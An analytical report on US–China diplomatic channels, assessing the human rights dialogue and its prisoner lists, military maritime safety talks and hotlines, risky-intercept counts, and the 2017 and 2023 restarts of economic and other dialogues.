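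The two governments held 19 rounds of the dialogue between 1990 and August 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Human Rights in China and U.S. Policy* (2017). Beijing called the December 2002 round the 13th, while Washington had announced it as the 11th (International Campaign for Tibet, 2002). The total of 19 fits the Chinese count. Kamm remarked in *Engaging China on Human Rights* (2004) that "no one at the State Department is keeping score".

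The rounds were irregular. Kamm recalled little communication on human rights from 1995 to 1997, and the two governments held only three rounds between May 1999 and the end of 2009.

| Dialogue halted | Likely cause | Next round |
|---|---|---|
| May 1999 | NATO bombed China's embassy in Belgrade | October 2001 |
| March 2004 | The United States sponsored a UN resolution criticizing China | May 2008 |
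| 2014 | Obama met the Dalai Lama | August 2015 |
| 2016 | Disputed | None |

The Congressional Research Service says that Beijing suspended the dialogue in 2016, possibly because the United States had led 12 countries in criticizing China at the UN that March. China Daily (2016), a state newspaper, complained that eagerness to pass judgment ruins a dialogue. But Kamm later wrote that the Obama administration suspended the talks and that Beijing had signaled it was willing to hold another round. The Trump administration chose not to revive the talks. It left human rights out of its four new dialogues in 2017, and Secretary of State Rex Tillerson said the subject did not need a separate conversation.

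### Two days in Kunming

Dui Hua's *US-China Rights Dialogue an Exercise in Insanity* (2013) describes the July 2013 round in Kunming. Uzra Zeya, an acting assistant secretary of state, led a team that included officials from the Justice Department and the National Security Council. Li Junhua of China's foreign ministry brought officials responsible for courts, ethnic minorities and the environment.

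The Americans raised more than 30 individual cases and complained about repression in Tibet and Xinjiang. The Chinese criticized American treatment of minorities, immigrants and prisoners, and the email surveillance that Edward Snowden had just revealed. The Chinese hosts showed the Americans a women's prison and a mosque. Afterwards Zeya told reporters that human rights in China were getting worse, and China's foreign ministry said they had never been better.

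The two sides agreed only to hold a November meeting of legal experts and another round in 2014, but no round took place that year.

Chinese officials sometimes came close to reciting their answers. At the 2011 round in Beijing, an official from the Ministry of Public Security shuffled through papers whenever the Americans named a detainee. Asked about the artist Ai Weiwei, the official repeated what a government spokesman had already told the press, according to Dui Hua's *Rights Dialogue Tough Words, Few Results* (2011). The day after the round, the authorities released one missing human rights lawyer, Teng Biao, and detained another, Li Fangping.

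### The same UN visits, credited twice

China made its most specific promises in the December 2002 round, when it agreed to invite, without conditions, UN investigators on religious intolerance, arbitrary detention and torture. Lorne Craner, the assistant secretary of state who led the American side, called this "incremental but unprecedented progress" in the U.S. State Department's *China Making Progress on Human Rights, Craner Says* (2002).

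These promises helped persuade President George W. Bush not to seek a UN resolution against China in 2003, according to the US government broadcaster VOA (2003). That August the State Department complained that China had not kept the promises. The United States sponsored a resolution in 2004, and China suspended the dialogue.

China then did some of what it had promised. It let the investigators on arbitrary detention visit in September 2004, and by March 2005 it had agreed to visits by the other two, according to the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Senior U.S. Diplomat Announces that the United States Will Not Offer* (2005). The Bush administration cited all three as reasons not to seek a resolution that year. China therefore got credit twice for the same concessions, and it delivered most of what it did deliver while the dialogue was closed.

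### What happened to the prisoners on the lists

The Americans handed over a list of prisoners before or during a round and asked what had happened to them. Dui Hua's testimony and newsletters show that the replies dwindled.

| American list | Chinese replies |
|---|---|
| 75 names, summer 2001 | Detailed information on 68 |
| More than 130 names, May 2008 round | About 40 percent |
| May 2010 round | About a third |
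| Lists submitted since 2011 | Nothing in writing by the summer of 2013 |

In July 2012 China's foreign ministry decided that the department running the dialogues would stop accepting lists. Li took one at Kunming but said it would be the last. The Americans presented another in 2015, with more than 100 cases.

A reply may show that officials have looked at a case, but it does not free the prisoner. In testimony published by Dui Hua (2006), Kamm reported that 60 people on the 2001 list were in prison when China prepared its answer. Over the next five years, China released 27 of them early and shortened the sentences of four more. He said this was three times the rate for the other political prisoners he knew about. If the list caused the whole difference, it helped about 20 of those 31 people.

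The true number is probably lower. China told the Americans what had happened to most of the people on the list, but Kamm could easily miss the early release of a prisoner nobody had asked about. The list also included famous dissidents, whom Beijing had the most reason to trade. Other governments raised some of the same names, and Kamm gave much of the credit to China's decision to improve relations with Washington after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

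Dui Hua (2008) published a smaller comparison of 19 prisoners. Six of the eight named on lists got shorter sentences, compared with three of the 11 others. If lists made no difference, a gap at least this large in favor of the listed prisoners would occur by chance about one time in 18. This evidence is modest, but it points in the same direction.

Dui Hua has an interest in showing that prisoner lists help, since preparing them is much of its work and the State Department helped pay for its database. Still, its accounts of individual cases are detailed enough to be believable. Between 2002 and 2011, the foundation included the military historian Xu Zerong on 28 lists, submitted directly or through others, and received 26 replies. Dui Hua says these efforts contributed to three reductions in his sentence, totaling 24 months.

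Publishing such results made China less willing to accept the lists. In 2005 China's Ministry of Justice, which runs the prisons, refused to take any more of them from Kamm. A foreign ministry official later told him that the Justice Ministry disliked the impression that foreign pressure, rather than the normal workings of Chinese law, had freed prisoners.

By 2010, fewer listed prisoners were having their sentences changed than a decade earlier, according to Dui Hua's *Political Prisoners in China* (2010).

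### The release of Rebiya Kadeer

Rebiya Kadeer was a wealthy Uyghur businesswoman who ran a job-training program for women. Chinese police detained her in August 1999 while she was on her way to meet American congressional staff, and a court sentenced her to eight years in prison for "illegally providing state intelligence abroad", according to Dui Hua (2005).

Her name was on the 2001 list, and her case was one of the State Department's highest priorities in the dialogue. On March 3, 2004, a court took a year off her sentence. China suspended the dialogue 20 days later. On March 17, 2005, it released her on medical parole and let her fly to the United States. If her sentence ran from her arrest, she got out about 17 months early.

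The same day, American officials confirmed that they would not seek a UN resolution against China, according to Radio Free Asia's *China Frees Rebiya Kadeer* (2005). Michael Kozak, then the State Department's acting head of human rights, told a House subcommittee that Washington had warned Beijing that the decision would depend on concrete steps, and he listed Kadeer's release among them. *Bittersweet Release of Prominent Uighur Prisoner* (Lobe, 2005) reported that Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch also saw the release as part of a trade, though they disliked it.

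The separate bargain almost certainly determined when she was released, since the dialogue was suspended and its last formal round had been 27 months earlier. The earlier rounds probably helped by showing Beijing which prisoner's release Washington would value most. The one-year reduction in her sentence in 2004, before the suspension, may also owe something to the dialogue. But Congress and the American ambassador were raising her case too, so Beijing would have known of Washington's interest in her without the dialogue.

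Washington gave up very little, because the resolution had no chance of passing. China had blocked nearly all the earlier ones with motions to take no action. But Beijing had sent about 40 diplomats to Geneva in 2004 to fight that year's resolution, so it evidently saw some value in avoiding even a resolution that would fail.

### Whether talks could replace pressure

Critics argue that the dialogue let both governments claim progress simply by meeting. It set no benchmarks or penalties, and it allowed officials to keep human rights out of more important meetings. Chinese officials wanted the 2011 round partly to keep the subject out of the Strategic and Economic Dialogue. They agreed to the round after an American official warned that human rights would otherwise come up repeatedly at the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, but the Americans raised the subject there anyway.

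The events of 1994 and 1995 come closest to testing whether talks can replace pressure. In 1994 President Bill Clinton stopped making China's trade status depend on human rights. Chinese officials had said they would respond to less pressure with improvements of their own, and at first they did. That December the Justice Ministry answered one of Kamm's prisoner lists in writing for the first time, and it soon agreed to take 100 more names. Ge Hu, a teacher on a 1994 list, got medical release seven days after Kamm asked about him.

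In May 1995 the United States gave Taiwan's president a visa, and the ministry stopped supplying information. It resumed only after President Jiang Zemin's state visit to Washington in October 1997, which Beijing had badly wanted. The visa dispute makes this an imperfect test, but cooperation that depended on goodwill ended at the first serious quarrel. China also became more helpful in 2000, when it wanted permanent normal trade relations with the United States. As with fentanyl, Beijing tended to act when it could get something in return.

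Public pressure without a bargain has a poor record too. At a UN review in 2013, China accepted 204 recommendations on human rights. The Network of Chinese Human Rights Defenders, an activist group, later found that China had fully carried out three of them and partly carried out 43.

Defenders therefore make a more limited case. Obama administration officials said the dialogue let them state American positions regularly, and that they could still raise human rights elsewhere. Kamm argued that it saved a few people and produced useful information. By asking about cases, he and others learned of a rule allowing medical parole after a prisoner had served a third of the sentence, which helped free Ngawang Choephel, a Tibetan music scholar serving 18 years. Li Fangping, the lawyer detained after the 2011 round, said two years later that the dialogue achieved little in the short term but made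 more Chinese people aware of their rights. That effect on awareness is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

The European Union's dialogue is a useful check, because European diplomats usually met their Chinese counterparts twice a year and relied more on quiet persuasion. Kinzelbach (2015), in *The EU's Human Rights Dialogue with China*, reconstructed those talks from classified EU documents and interviews with diplomats, officials and human rights experts. According to GPPi (2014), a research institute, she found that Beijing had become much less willing to listen behind closed doors, and concluded that the EU should use leverage to change China's calculations. Human Rights Watch, in *Underestimating Bad Faith* (2014), took her book as ample evidence that quiet diplomacy had done little good.

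Europe's experience counts against Dui Hua's 2010 proposal to Congress to hold the American dialogue twice a year, as the Europeans did. China was already cutting back the European talks. It canceled the second round of 2010 and limited the 2011 round to one day. Participants said one day gave Western diplomats two to three hours at most to speak, after Chinese statements and pauses for translation.

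### Why it produced so little

Dui Hua wrote in 2011 that the human rights dialogue had arguably done less than any other US–China dialogue to resolve basic differences. The dialogue's record supports that judgment. Western governments wanted China to treat people better, while China wanted to persuade them that it was already doing so. The United States and China at least shared a goal on climate, but American success in the human rights dialogue often meant getting China to free someone the Communist Party considered a threat to its rule.

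No powerful Chinese agency gained from releasing dissidents, whereas environmental regulators had their own reasons to want cleaner air. The foreign ministry ran the human rights dialogue, but other ministries controlled the police and prisons. Kamm asked the foreign ministry to get the Justice Ministry to accept his lists again, but the foreign ministry could not or would not.

The Supreme People's Court was a partial exception. Between 2003 and 2005, its judges led the Chinese side in talks on parole with American legal experts, which continued despite the suspension. Just before the last session, Shandong province issued rules that banned parole for people convicted of endangering state security. Just after it, Guangdong issued rules that allowed parole in exceptional cases, according to Dui Hua's *Promise and Reality* (2009). Dui Hua said only that the talks had possibly contributed,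 and a comparison of two provinces can't support a much stronger claim.

In 2007 the court also regained the power to review every death sentence, which contributed to a significant fall in executions. European governments had pressed China on the death penalty for years. The United States was in a weak position to do so, since in 2004 it still executed people for crimes they had committed as minors. The court had its own reasons to want the reform, because it gained power from it.

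The two governments also never agreed on what would count as success. When China suspended the dialogue in 2004, a State Department spokesman said the last few rounds "didn't lead anywhere". Kamm wrote that this surprised the Chinese officials who had arranged the release of dozens of prisoners and supplied information on more than 200. A year later, the American list of Chinese improvements included both Kadeer's release and a spokesman's statement that no law stopped parents from teaching their children religion.

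## What incident records show about military safety talks and hotlines

The United States and China both want to avoid accidental clashes between their forces, so military safety should be easier to discuss than human rights. But they disagree about whether American forces should be so close to China at all. Under the law of the sea, a coastal state controls the fish and minerals within 200 nautical miles of its shores. The United States holds that foreign militaries may still patrol and gather intelligence there, and China objects. The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998 was partly an American attempt to narrow this dispute, according to UNCLOS Debate's *U.S. and China have established a bilateral forum to resolve differences*.

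### What the two militaries agreed

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Agreement Between the Department of Defense of the United States of America* (1998) set up meetings but no rules for captains or pilots. An admiral or general leads each delegation at an annual meeting of two or three days. Experts meet in working groups, and the two sides can arrange special meetings about particular problems.

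Neither side has to tell the other about exercises or patrols. Each side only has to notify the other in writing when it cannot take part in a meeting, and give three months' notice before ending the agreement. The details of the talks stay private, apart from an agreed summary. This privacy lets officers speak more frankly, but it also prevents outsiders from learning whether they discussed a particular incident or changed anything afterward.

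The defense telephone link came ten years later. The United States first suggested it in 2003, and it was China's first direct military line with another country, according to SpaceWar's *China And US Nuclear Talks Lead To New Military Hotline*. The Pentagon announced a formal agreement in February 2008, as Patterson reported in *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries*. In April, Defense Secretary Robert Gates tested the line with a brief call congratulating his Chinese counterpart on a promotion, according to Baker (2008) in *Gates Tests Phone Connection with China*. The link connects two ministries, and neither minister has to take a call. It can help contain a crisis, but it cannot warn two pilots who are about to collide.

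In November 2014, three months after a Chinese fighter flew within about 30 feet of a US Navy patrol plane, the two militaries signed two memoranda. One lets each side notify the other of major changes in defense policy and invite observers to exercises, but both steps are voluntary. The other sets rules for encounters between ships and, since a September 2015 supplement, between aircraft.

The new rules for ships added little law, because both countries had already accepted the international regulations on preventing collisions, which also apply to warships. The rules for aircraft were newer, but they are mostly phrased as what crews "should" do, such as keep a safe distance and avoid "uncivil language or unfriendly physical gestures" (The Himalayan Times, *China, US stress good manners in avoiding aerial incidents*). Bonnie Glaser, then at CSIS, told NDTV that the rules applied wherever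 the two militaries might meet, but that an aggressive operator could ignore them.

### The collision near Hainan

On April 1, 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane about 70 miles from the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died. The damaged American plane landed on the island, and China held its crew of 24 for 11 days. The US government said the fighter had flown dangerously close, while the Chinese government said the American plane had swerved into it.

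The maritime agreement was three years old by then and contributed almost nothing to ending the crisis. American officials had trouble getting their Chinese counterparts to take calls in the first hours, and the US ambassador and China's foreign ministry negotiated the crew's release. The two militaries did not discuss the collision under the agreement until September, at a special meeting in Guam. They held their third annual meeting the following April, in what an American announcement distributed by the Office of International Information Programs (2002) called a "professional and cooperative atmosphere". It would have been at least their fourth if they had met every year.

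The agreement gave officers a forum to discuss the collision after the emergency, but it is much less clear that the discussions changed how Chinese crews behaved. In March 2009, about a week after senior defense officials from both countries met in Beijing, five Chinese vessels crowded the *Impeccable*, an American surveillance ship, in the same waters south of Hainan.

### The balloon and the unanswered call

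On February 4, 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina after it had drifted across the United States. Washington said the balloon was gathering intelligence. The Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and China's defense minister, Wei Fenghe, but Beijing declined. China's defense ministry said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation because it had used force against what the ministry called a civilian airship.

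The call could not have saved the balloon, and no fighting followed. But the telephone link existed for situations like this, with both publics angry and each government unsure what the other would do next. The line worked, but China chose not to use it. Washington had also put off talking when Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing the day before the shootdown. He met China's top diplomat in Munich two weeks later, so Beijing was still willing to talk at that level.

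Lower-level commanders did no better. Admiral John Aquilino, who led American forces in the Pacific, said in October 2023 that he had been asking to speak with the commanders of China's Eastern and Southern theaters for nearly two and a half years. "I have yet to have one of those requests accepted," he said, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. He must therefore have started asking in 2021, and had already gone more than a year without a conversation when China canceled talks between theater commanders over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

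### What the count of risky intercepts can show

In an intercept, a fighter flies out to meet a foreign aircraft, usually to identify it or escort it away. Most intercepts are routine. According to Fox News, the Pentagon counted more than 180 Chinese intercepts of US aircraft that it considered coercive and risky between the fall of 2021 and the fall of 2023, more than in the whole previous decade. It also counted about 100 similar incidents involving American allies.

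The unsafe interceptions then nearly stopped. On October 24, 2023, a Chinese fighter came within ten feet of an American B-52 bomber over the South China Sea. About two months later, two defense officials told CNN that there had been no major incident since (*China’s unsafe interceptions of US military aircraft have dropped off*). At the earlier rate, the Pentagon would have expected about 15 in two months, so the drop is very unlikely to be luck.

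The decline began before Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts, so neither their summit nor the talks that followed could have started it. The summit took place on November 15, three weeks after the B-52 incident. The two countries' top generals spoke in December, and the maritime talks resumed only the following April.

Preparations for the summit are a better explanation. Ely Ratner, a senior Pentagon official, had described the intercepts as a "centralized campaign" to make the United States change its operations. If he was right, Beijing could end the campaign with an order, and it had good reason to do so before Xi traveled to California. FireEye saw a similar drop in hacking just before Xi's state visit in 2015.

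The decline lasted beyond the summit. The U.S. Defense Department reported in late 2024 that China had made fewer risky intercepts since late 2023. CBS News noted that this coincided with an increase in talks, though some unsafe flights continued. The talks may well have helped keep risky intercepts down, much as the restored drug talks probably prolonged the fentanyl shortage. But a general improvement in relations could have led to both the talks and the drop in intercepts.

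The count itself has several weaknesses:

- American officers decide which intercepts are risky, and the Pentagon gave details of only 15 of the 180, according to ASPI's *China’s air and maritime coercion*. The photographs and videos make those 15 fairly convincing, but outsiders cannot check the rest.
- The Pentagon did not say how many flights its aircraft made near China. If it halved its patrols, the number of risky intercepts could fall by half without any change in how Chinese pilots fly.
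- It gave a total for two years but no monthly figures, so nobody can tell whether intercepts became more frequent after China canceled the maritime talks in August 2022.
- It did not count American conduct that China considers dangerous. China's defense ministry released its own video in October 2023, of an American destroyer that it accused of harassing Chinese ships.

A bigger problem is that the number of deliberate intercepts may be a poor measure of what safety talks are meant to achieve. Officers can use talks to correct a misunderstanding about radio signals or safe distances, but not to stop a pilot from flying close if his superiors have told him to. The 2014 rules were in force throughout the two-year campaign, so the pilots already had guidance.

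The accidents that talks might prevent are too rare for their number to show whether talks work. There has been one fatal collision since the 1998 agreement. Suppose such a collision would happen once every 25 years without talks, and that talks halve the risk. Over 50 years there would be one collision on average instead of two, a difference that chance could easily produce. Incident records therefore neither demonstrate nor rule out a large benefit from the maritime talks.

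### Interruptions and resumptions

| Interruption | Government responsible | Reason | What resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1999 | China | NATO bombed China's embassy in Belgrade | Senior defense talks, January 2000 |
| April 2001 | United States | Collision near Hainan | Special maritime meeting, September 2001 |
| October 2008 | China | US arms sales to Taiwan | Senior defense talks, February 2009 |
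| January 2010 | China | US arms sales to Taiwan | Maritime talks, October 2010 |
| August 2022 | China | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | Call between top generals, December 2023; maritime talks, April 2024 |
| November 2024 (ministers only) | China | US arms sales to Taiwan | Ministers met in October 2025 |

Excluding the ministers' quarrel of 2024, either the maritime talks or military contacts in general were shut for a little under four of the nearly 29 years since the agreement. The channel was therefore open about 87 percent of the time, but contacts closed in at least three crises: after the 1999 bombing, after the 2001 collision and in August 2022.

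The gaps between sessions were sometimes longer than the suspensions. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) Working Group* (2024), released when the talks resumed, dates the previous session to December 2021. China cancelled the talks eight months after that session, so the suspension accounts for 20 months of the 28-month gap.

More recent disputes have disrupted military talks less. China's defense minister refused to meet Austin in November 2024, the first breakdown in a year of restored talks (Robertson 2024, *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*). The annual maritime session was held in Shandong two weeks earlier, and the next one went ahead in Hawaii in November 2025. In December 2025 the United States approved about $11 billion in arms for Taiwan, far more than the packages that led China to suspend contacts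 in 2008 and 2010, but the maritime working group still met in Hawaii the following May.

It met again in Shanghai from November 18 to 20, 2026, alongside the annual meeting. The officers reviewed how each side had followed the rules for encounters and chose topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). A newer group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting in Washington on November 2 and 3. A Pentagon director for China policy and a Chinese senior colonel led the meeting and discussed additional channels for use in a crisis (Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026)).

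After Presidents Trump and Xi held a summit in September, the two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). The Russian magazine Profil, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that by mid-November disagreements inside the US administration were slowing the negotiations. Global Times did not report a signing when it covered the Shanghai talks, a day after the presidents had met again in Shenzhen. If the report about the disagreements is right, Washington is responsible for at least some of the delay.

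### Why a line may go unanswered

Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy in the Biden White House, said in 2021 that the hotline had rung for hours in an empty room the few times Americans tried it. One common explanation is that Chinese officers have no authority to speak until the leadership has decided what to say. The armed forces answer to the Communist Party's Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. China's defense minister, unlike the American defense secretary, does not command troops. A Chinese officer who answers too early could contradict the position the party later adopts.

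This is a good explanation for silence in the first hours of a crisis, as in April 2001. It does not explain why two theater commanders ignored Aquilino for more than two years, or why Beijing gave a political reason for declining Austin's call after the balloon incident. In those cases China's leaders had time to decide, and evidently decided against talking.

Chinese officials also worry that safety measures would encourage the United States to patrol more often and closer to China. American analysts have heard them compare such measures to giving a speeding driver a seat belt. On this view, some risk is useful because it makes Washington cautious. Li Shangfu, who succeeded Wei as defense minister, argued in Singapore in June 2023 that the way to avoid accidents was for other countries to keep their warships and military aircraft away from China's waters.

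The United States replies that the patrols are lawful and will continue, so refusing to talk only makes them more dangerous for both sides. Austin told the same conference that the "right time to talk is now" and that dialogue was necessary and should not be a reward, as Yeo (2023) reported in *Austin seeks meeting with China, says ‘right time to talk is now’*. That day a Chinese destroyer cut across the bow of an American one in the Taiwan Strait.

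The history of the patrols supports the American side on this point. The United States resumed surveillance flights off China's coast within about five weeks of the 2001 collision. Since a fatal accident and the detention of 24 Americans stopped the flights for no longer than that, China is unlikely to reduce them by not answering hotline calls. The Chinese argument is stronger for patrols that Washington sends mainly to make a political point, because those are easier to reschedule.

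The United States usually requests these calls, so China can also protest by refusing them, with little immediate harm to itself. Washington contributed to one of the refusals. It had sanctioned Li in 2018 over Chinese purchases of Russian weapons and kept the sanctions after he became defense minister, and Beijing cited them when he declined to meet Austin in Singapore. Austin could have met Li without lifting the sanctions, but China's objection was unsurprising.

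### The agreement with the Soviet Union

After collisions and near misses between their navies in the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. Unlike the US–China agreement of 1998, it contained rules from the start. For example, it barred ships from aiming guns or missile launchers at each other in mock attacks, and it required each side to warn mariners before dangerous exercises. Naval officers reviewed incidents every year and could raise complaints through their attachés without involving diplomats.

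The US–Soviet reviews continued after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979 and after it shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board in 1983. Both sides had large navies that followed each other around the world, so each needed protection from the other's reckless captains. In 1998 China's navy rarely sailed far from home, and its leaders saw the problem mostly as American ships coming too close. This difference probably mattered more than the wording of either the US–Soviet or the US–China agreement. It is shrinking, because China's navy now operates much farther from its coast.

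Even the US–Soviet agreement could not prevent a collision that one side wanted. In February 1988, two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea, where Moscow disputed their right to sail through its territorial waters. The two navies kept meeting afterward.

### Have narrow, regular talks lasted?

*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, cites the maritime agreement as a model for its proposed channel on AI incidents. The report, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that Washington and Beijing can sustain talks on shared risks if the talks are regular, narrow in scope, and of practical or strategic value to both sides.

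The maritime talks partly support this. They are narrow, and the two militaries were still holding them in late 2026, ten years after the last round of the much broader Strategic and Economic Dialogue. The format and subject are already agreed, which probably makes the talks easier to restart after a quarrel.

But the talks' scope stayed narrow throughout, so it cannot explain why they stopped in some years and continued in others. Meeting regularly did not stop Beijing from canceling them in August 2022 either. The talks stopped when Beijing valued them less than the protest it could make by canceling them. Godek and Elmgren's third condition is that both governments value the channel, but this is hard to use for prediction because the clearest sign that they value it is that they keep meeting.

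Their claim also depends on what it means to sustain a dialogue. The maritime talks have lasted nearly 29 years, so they are a success if it means that the channel still exists. But if it means that an American officer can reach a Chinese one on the day of a collision, they failed in 2001, and no collision has tested them since.

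## What two restarts show, in 2017 and in 2023

The maritime talks have kept the same design since 1998, but the two governments redesigned most of their other channels in 2017 and again in 2023.

| | 2017 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who wanted it | Both presidents, for different reasons | Washington asked first, and Beijing agreed in stages |
| Design | Four broad dialogues between cabinet members | Small working groups, mostly led by under secretaries and vice ministers |
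| Meetings | Five rounds in 17 months | 14 meetings of the two Treasury groups and two of the commercial group in 14 months |
| Main results | Market access for a few American products | Contacts and exercises for a financial crisis |
| End | Lapsed under the president who created them | Lapsed when a new president took office |

### The four dialogues agreed at Mar-a-Lago

Trump and Xi first met on April 6 and 7, 2017, at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's resort in Florida. They agreed on a Comprehensive Dialogue with four pillars: diplomacy and security, economics, law enforcement and cybersecurity, and social and cultural issues.

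Xi wanted a calm relationship with Washington before a Communist Party congress that October. Trump wanted a smaller trade deficit and Chinese pressure on North Korea. Within days he wrote publicly that China would get a better trade deal if it helped with North Korea, so the new economic channel was tied to a security problem from the start.

The new structure addressed one complaint about the Strategic and Economic Dialogue by giving each subject its own meeting. But each pillar was still very broad, and a cabinet member had to find time for it.

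### A trade plan with a deadline

At Mar-a-Lago the presidents also agreed on a 100-day plan for trade, which ran until July 16. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced the first results on May 11 and said they were more than the two countries had achieved in the history of their trade relations.

| Subject | Promise | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| American beef | China would admit it by July 16, after a ban that dated from 2003 | Shipments began in June, but sales stayed below $100 million a year through 2019 |
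| Natural gas | The United States would welcome Chinese buyers | Chinese companies bought more until China imposed tariffs on the gas in 2018 and raised them in 2019 |
| Payment cards | China would publish guidelines by July 16 for American companies to apply for licenses | China published them on time; American Express got its license in 2020 and Mastercard in 2023 |
| Credit ratings | China would let wholly foreign-owned firms offer them by July 16 | China changed the rule on time; S&P got approval in January 2019 |
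| Chinese cooked chicken | The United States would propose a rule admitting it by July 16 | The United States proposed the rule in June 2017 and finished it in November 2019 |

Both governments mostly met their deadlines, but often only by opening an application process, and the companies then waited years for the result. The United States was slow too, taking more than two years to finish its chicken rule.

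The plan also changed less than the list suggests. China had already announced in September 2016 that it would conditionally lift its beef ban. It had lost a WTO case over payment cards in 2012, so it was already obliged to do what it promised on cards in 2017. The gas promise changed no American law, and Chinese companies were already buying American gas. The plan probably sped up the beef decision, because the two sides had failed for years to agree on health rules and then agreed within weeks.

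The beef trade shows why early sales can be misleading. Judged by its first two years, China's 2017 promise looked nearly worthless. China at first required exporters to trace each animal and to avoid growth hormones, which most American producers use. It relaxed the rules under Phase One, and its purchases peaked in 2022, according to *Trump says China agreed to buy $17 billion of American beef* (Tang, 2026).

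### The round without a joint statement

The first round of the economic dialogue took place in Washington on July 19, 2017, three days after the 100-day plan ended. Ross and Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin led the American side, and Vice Premier Wang Yang led the Chinese side. Ross attacked the trade deficit in his opening remarks, while Wang warned that confrontation would hurt both countries. The two sides canceled their press conferences and issued no joint statement or list of results. They also failed to agree on a one-year plan to follow the 100-day one.

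The Americans wanted China to commit to measurable cuts in the deficit. According to press reports in August, China had offered to cut its steel capacity by 150 million tonnes, and Trump had refused because he preferred tariffs. If so, the round failed partly because the president did not want the kind of result a dialogue could produce. That month he ordered the investigation that led to the tariff war.

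The other three dialogues did not last much longer.

| Dialogue | Leaders (US / China) | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy and security | Rex Tillerson and James Mattis / Yang Jiechi | June 21, 2017 | November 9, 2018 |
| Economics | Steven Mnuchin and Wilbur Ross / Wang Yang | July 19, 2017 | July 19, 2017 |
| Social and cultural issues | Rex Tillerson / Liu Yandong | September 28, 2017 | September 28, 2017 |
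| Law enforcement and cybersecurity | Jeff Sessions and Elaine Duke / Guo Shengkun | October 4, 2017 | October 4, 2017 |

Neither government announced an end to any of these dialogues. The tariff war is the obvious explanation for why they stopped, except in the case of the security dialogue, whose second round took place after the United States had put tariffs on about $250 billion of Chinese goods.

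Personnel changes may also have mattered. By March 2018, Wang Yang, Liu Yandong and Guo Shengkun had all left the posts in which they had led their dialogues. Yang Jiechi kept responsibility for foreign policy, and his dialogue was the only one that met again. This may be a coincidence, since its second round took place even though the American side had lost Tillerson.

Trade talks continued without the economic dialogue. Liu He, who replaced Wang as the vice premier in charge, negotiated with Mnuchin in May 2018, and they announced that the tariff war was on hold. Ten days later the White House said it would go ahead with tariffs. By then China had dealt with two sets of American negotiators in a year and, if the reports about steel are right, Trump had overruled both.

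### From Bali to California

The second restart began on November 14, 2022, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Bali. China had suspended much of its cooperation three months earlier over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. The presidents agreed that senior officials would resume work on climate, debt and food security, and that Secretary of State Antony Blinken would visit Beijing.

The balloon crisis of February 2023 interrupted this plan. Blinken postponed his trip, and the climate talks did not resume. Pacific Forum (2024) describes them as stalled that spring, until John Kerry went to Beijing in July. The two presidents' agreement was therefore not enough to restart a channel, and one incident delayed most of the work by about half a year.

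National security adviser Jake Sullivan and Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, restored contact in May with two days of unannounced talks in Vienna. Blinken, Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen, Kerry and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo then visited Beijing between June and August. This sequence suggests Washington was keener than Beijing to rebuild the channels. But China's economy was recovering poorly from the pandemic and foreign investment was falling, so Beijing also had reasons to want calmer relations.

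Biden and Xi met again on November 15, 2023, in Woodside, California. They agreed to restore the military channels and counternarcotics cooperation, and to hold talks on AI. Climate talks had already resumed, so the governments had agreed to restore five of the eight items on Beijing's list of August 2022. The first call between theater commanders did not take place until September 2024, ten months after the summit.

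### The Treasury's two working groups

The Treasury and its Chinese counterparts launched an Economic Working Group and a Financial Working Group on September 22, 2023, before the summit, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Department Announces Launch of Economic and Financial Working Groups* (2023). China's finance ministry was the partner in the first and its central bank in the second.

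| Meeting | Economic group | Financial group |
|---|---|---|
| First | October 2023, by video | October 2023, by video |
| Second | Late 2023 | Late 2023 |
| Third | February 2024, Beijing | January 2024, Beijing |
| Fourth | April 2024, Washington | April 2024, Washington |
| Fifth | September 2024, Beijing | August 2024, Shanghai |
| Sixth | October 2024, Washington | October 2024, Washington |
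| Seventh | December 2024, Johannesburg | December 2024, Nanjing |

Each group met about every ten weeks, whereas the Strategic and Economic Dialogue had met once a year. The same officials also kept attending. Jay Shambaugh, a Treasury under secretary, and Liao Min, a vice minister of finance, led the economic group in April 2024, according to the South China Morning Post's *Senior US and Chinese officials hold talks on ‘industrial overcapacity’ and anti-money-laundering*. They still led it at the Johannesburg meeting that December, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2024).

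The groups could meet so often partly because they were small and scheduled meetings around conferences that the officials would have attended anyway. In October 2024, for example, they met alongside the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank.

The financial group has the better record. In June and July 2024, its experts worked on how central banks test the effects of climate change, how financial firms keep operating after a disruption, and what would happen if one of the world's largest banks failed, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* of the Shanghai meeting. A bank of that size has depositors, creditors and subsidiaries in many countries, so regulators who wind it up without telling each other can spread panic. Rehearsing such a failure is useful even if the two governments agree on little else.

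At the Shanghai meeting they also exchanged lists of officials to contact about financial stability, and letters on how they would share information during financial stress. Stars and Stripes (2024) called this a rare example of the two countries finding common ground. Global Times reported that their insurance regulators updated a memorandum on cooperation at the last meeting, and that China's central bank said the group had supported "professional and pragmatic communications".

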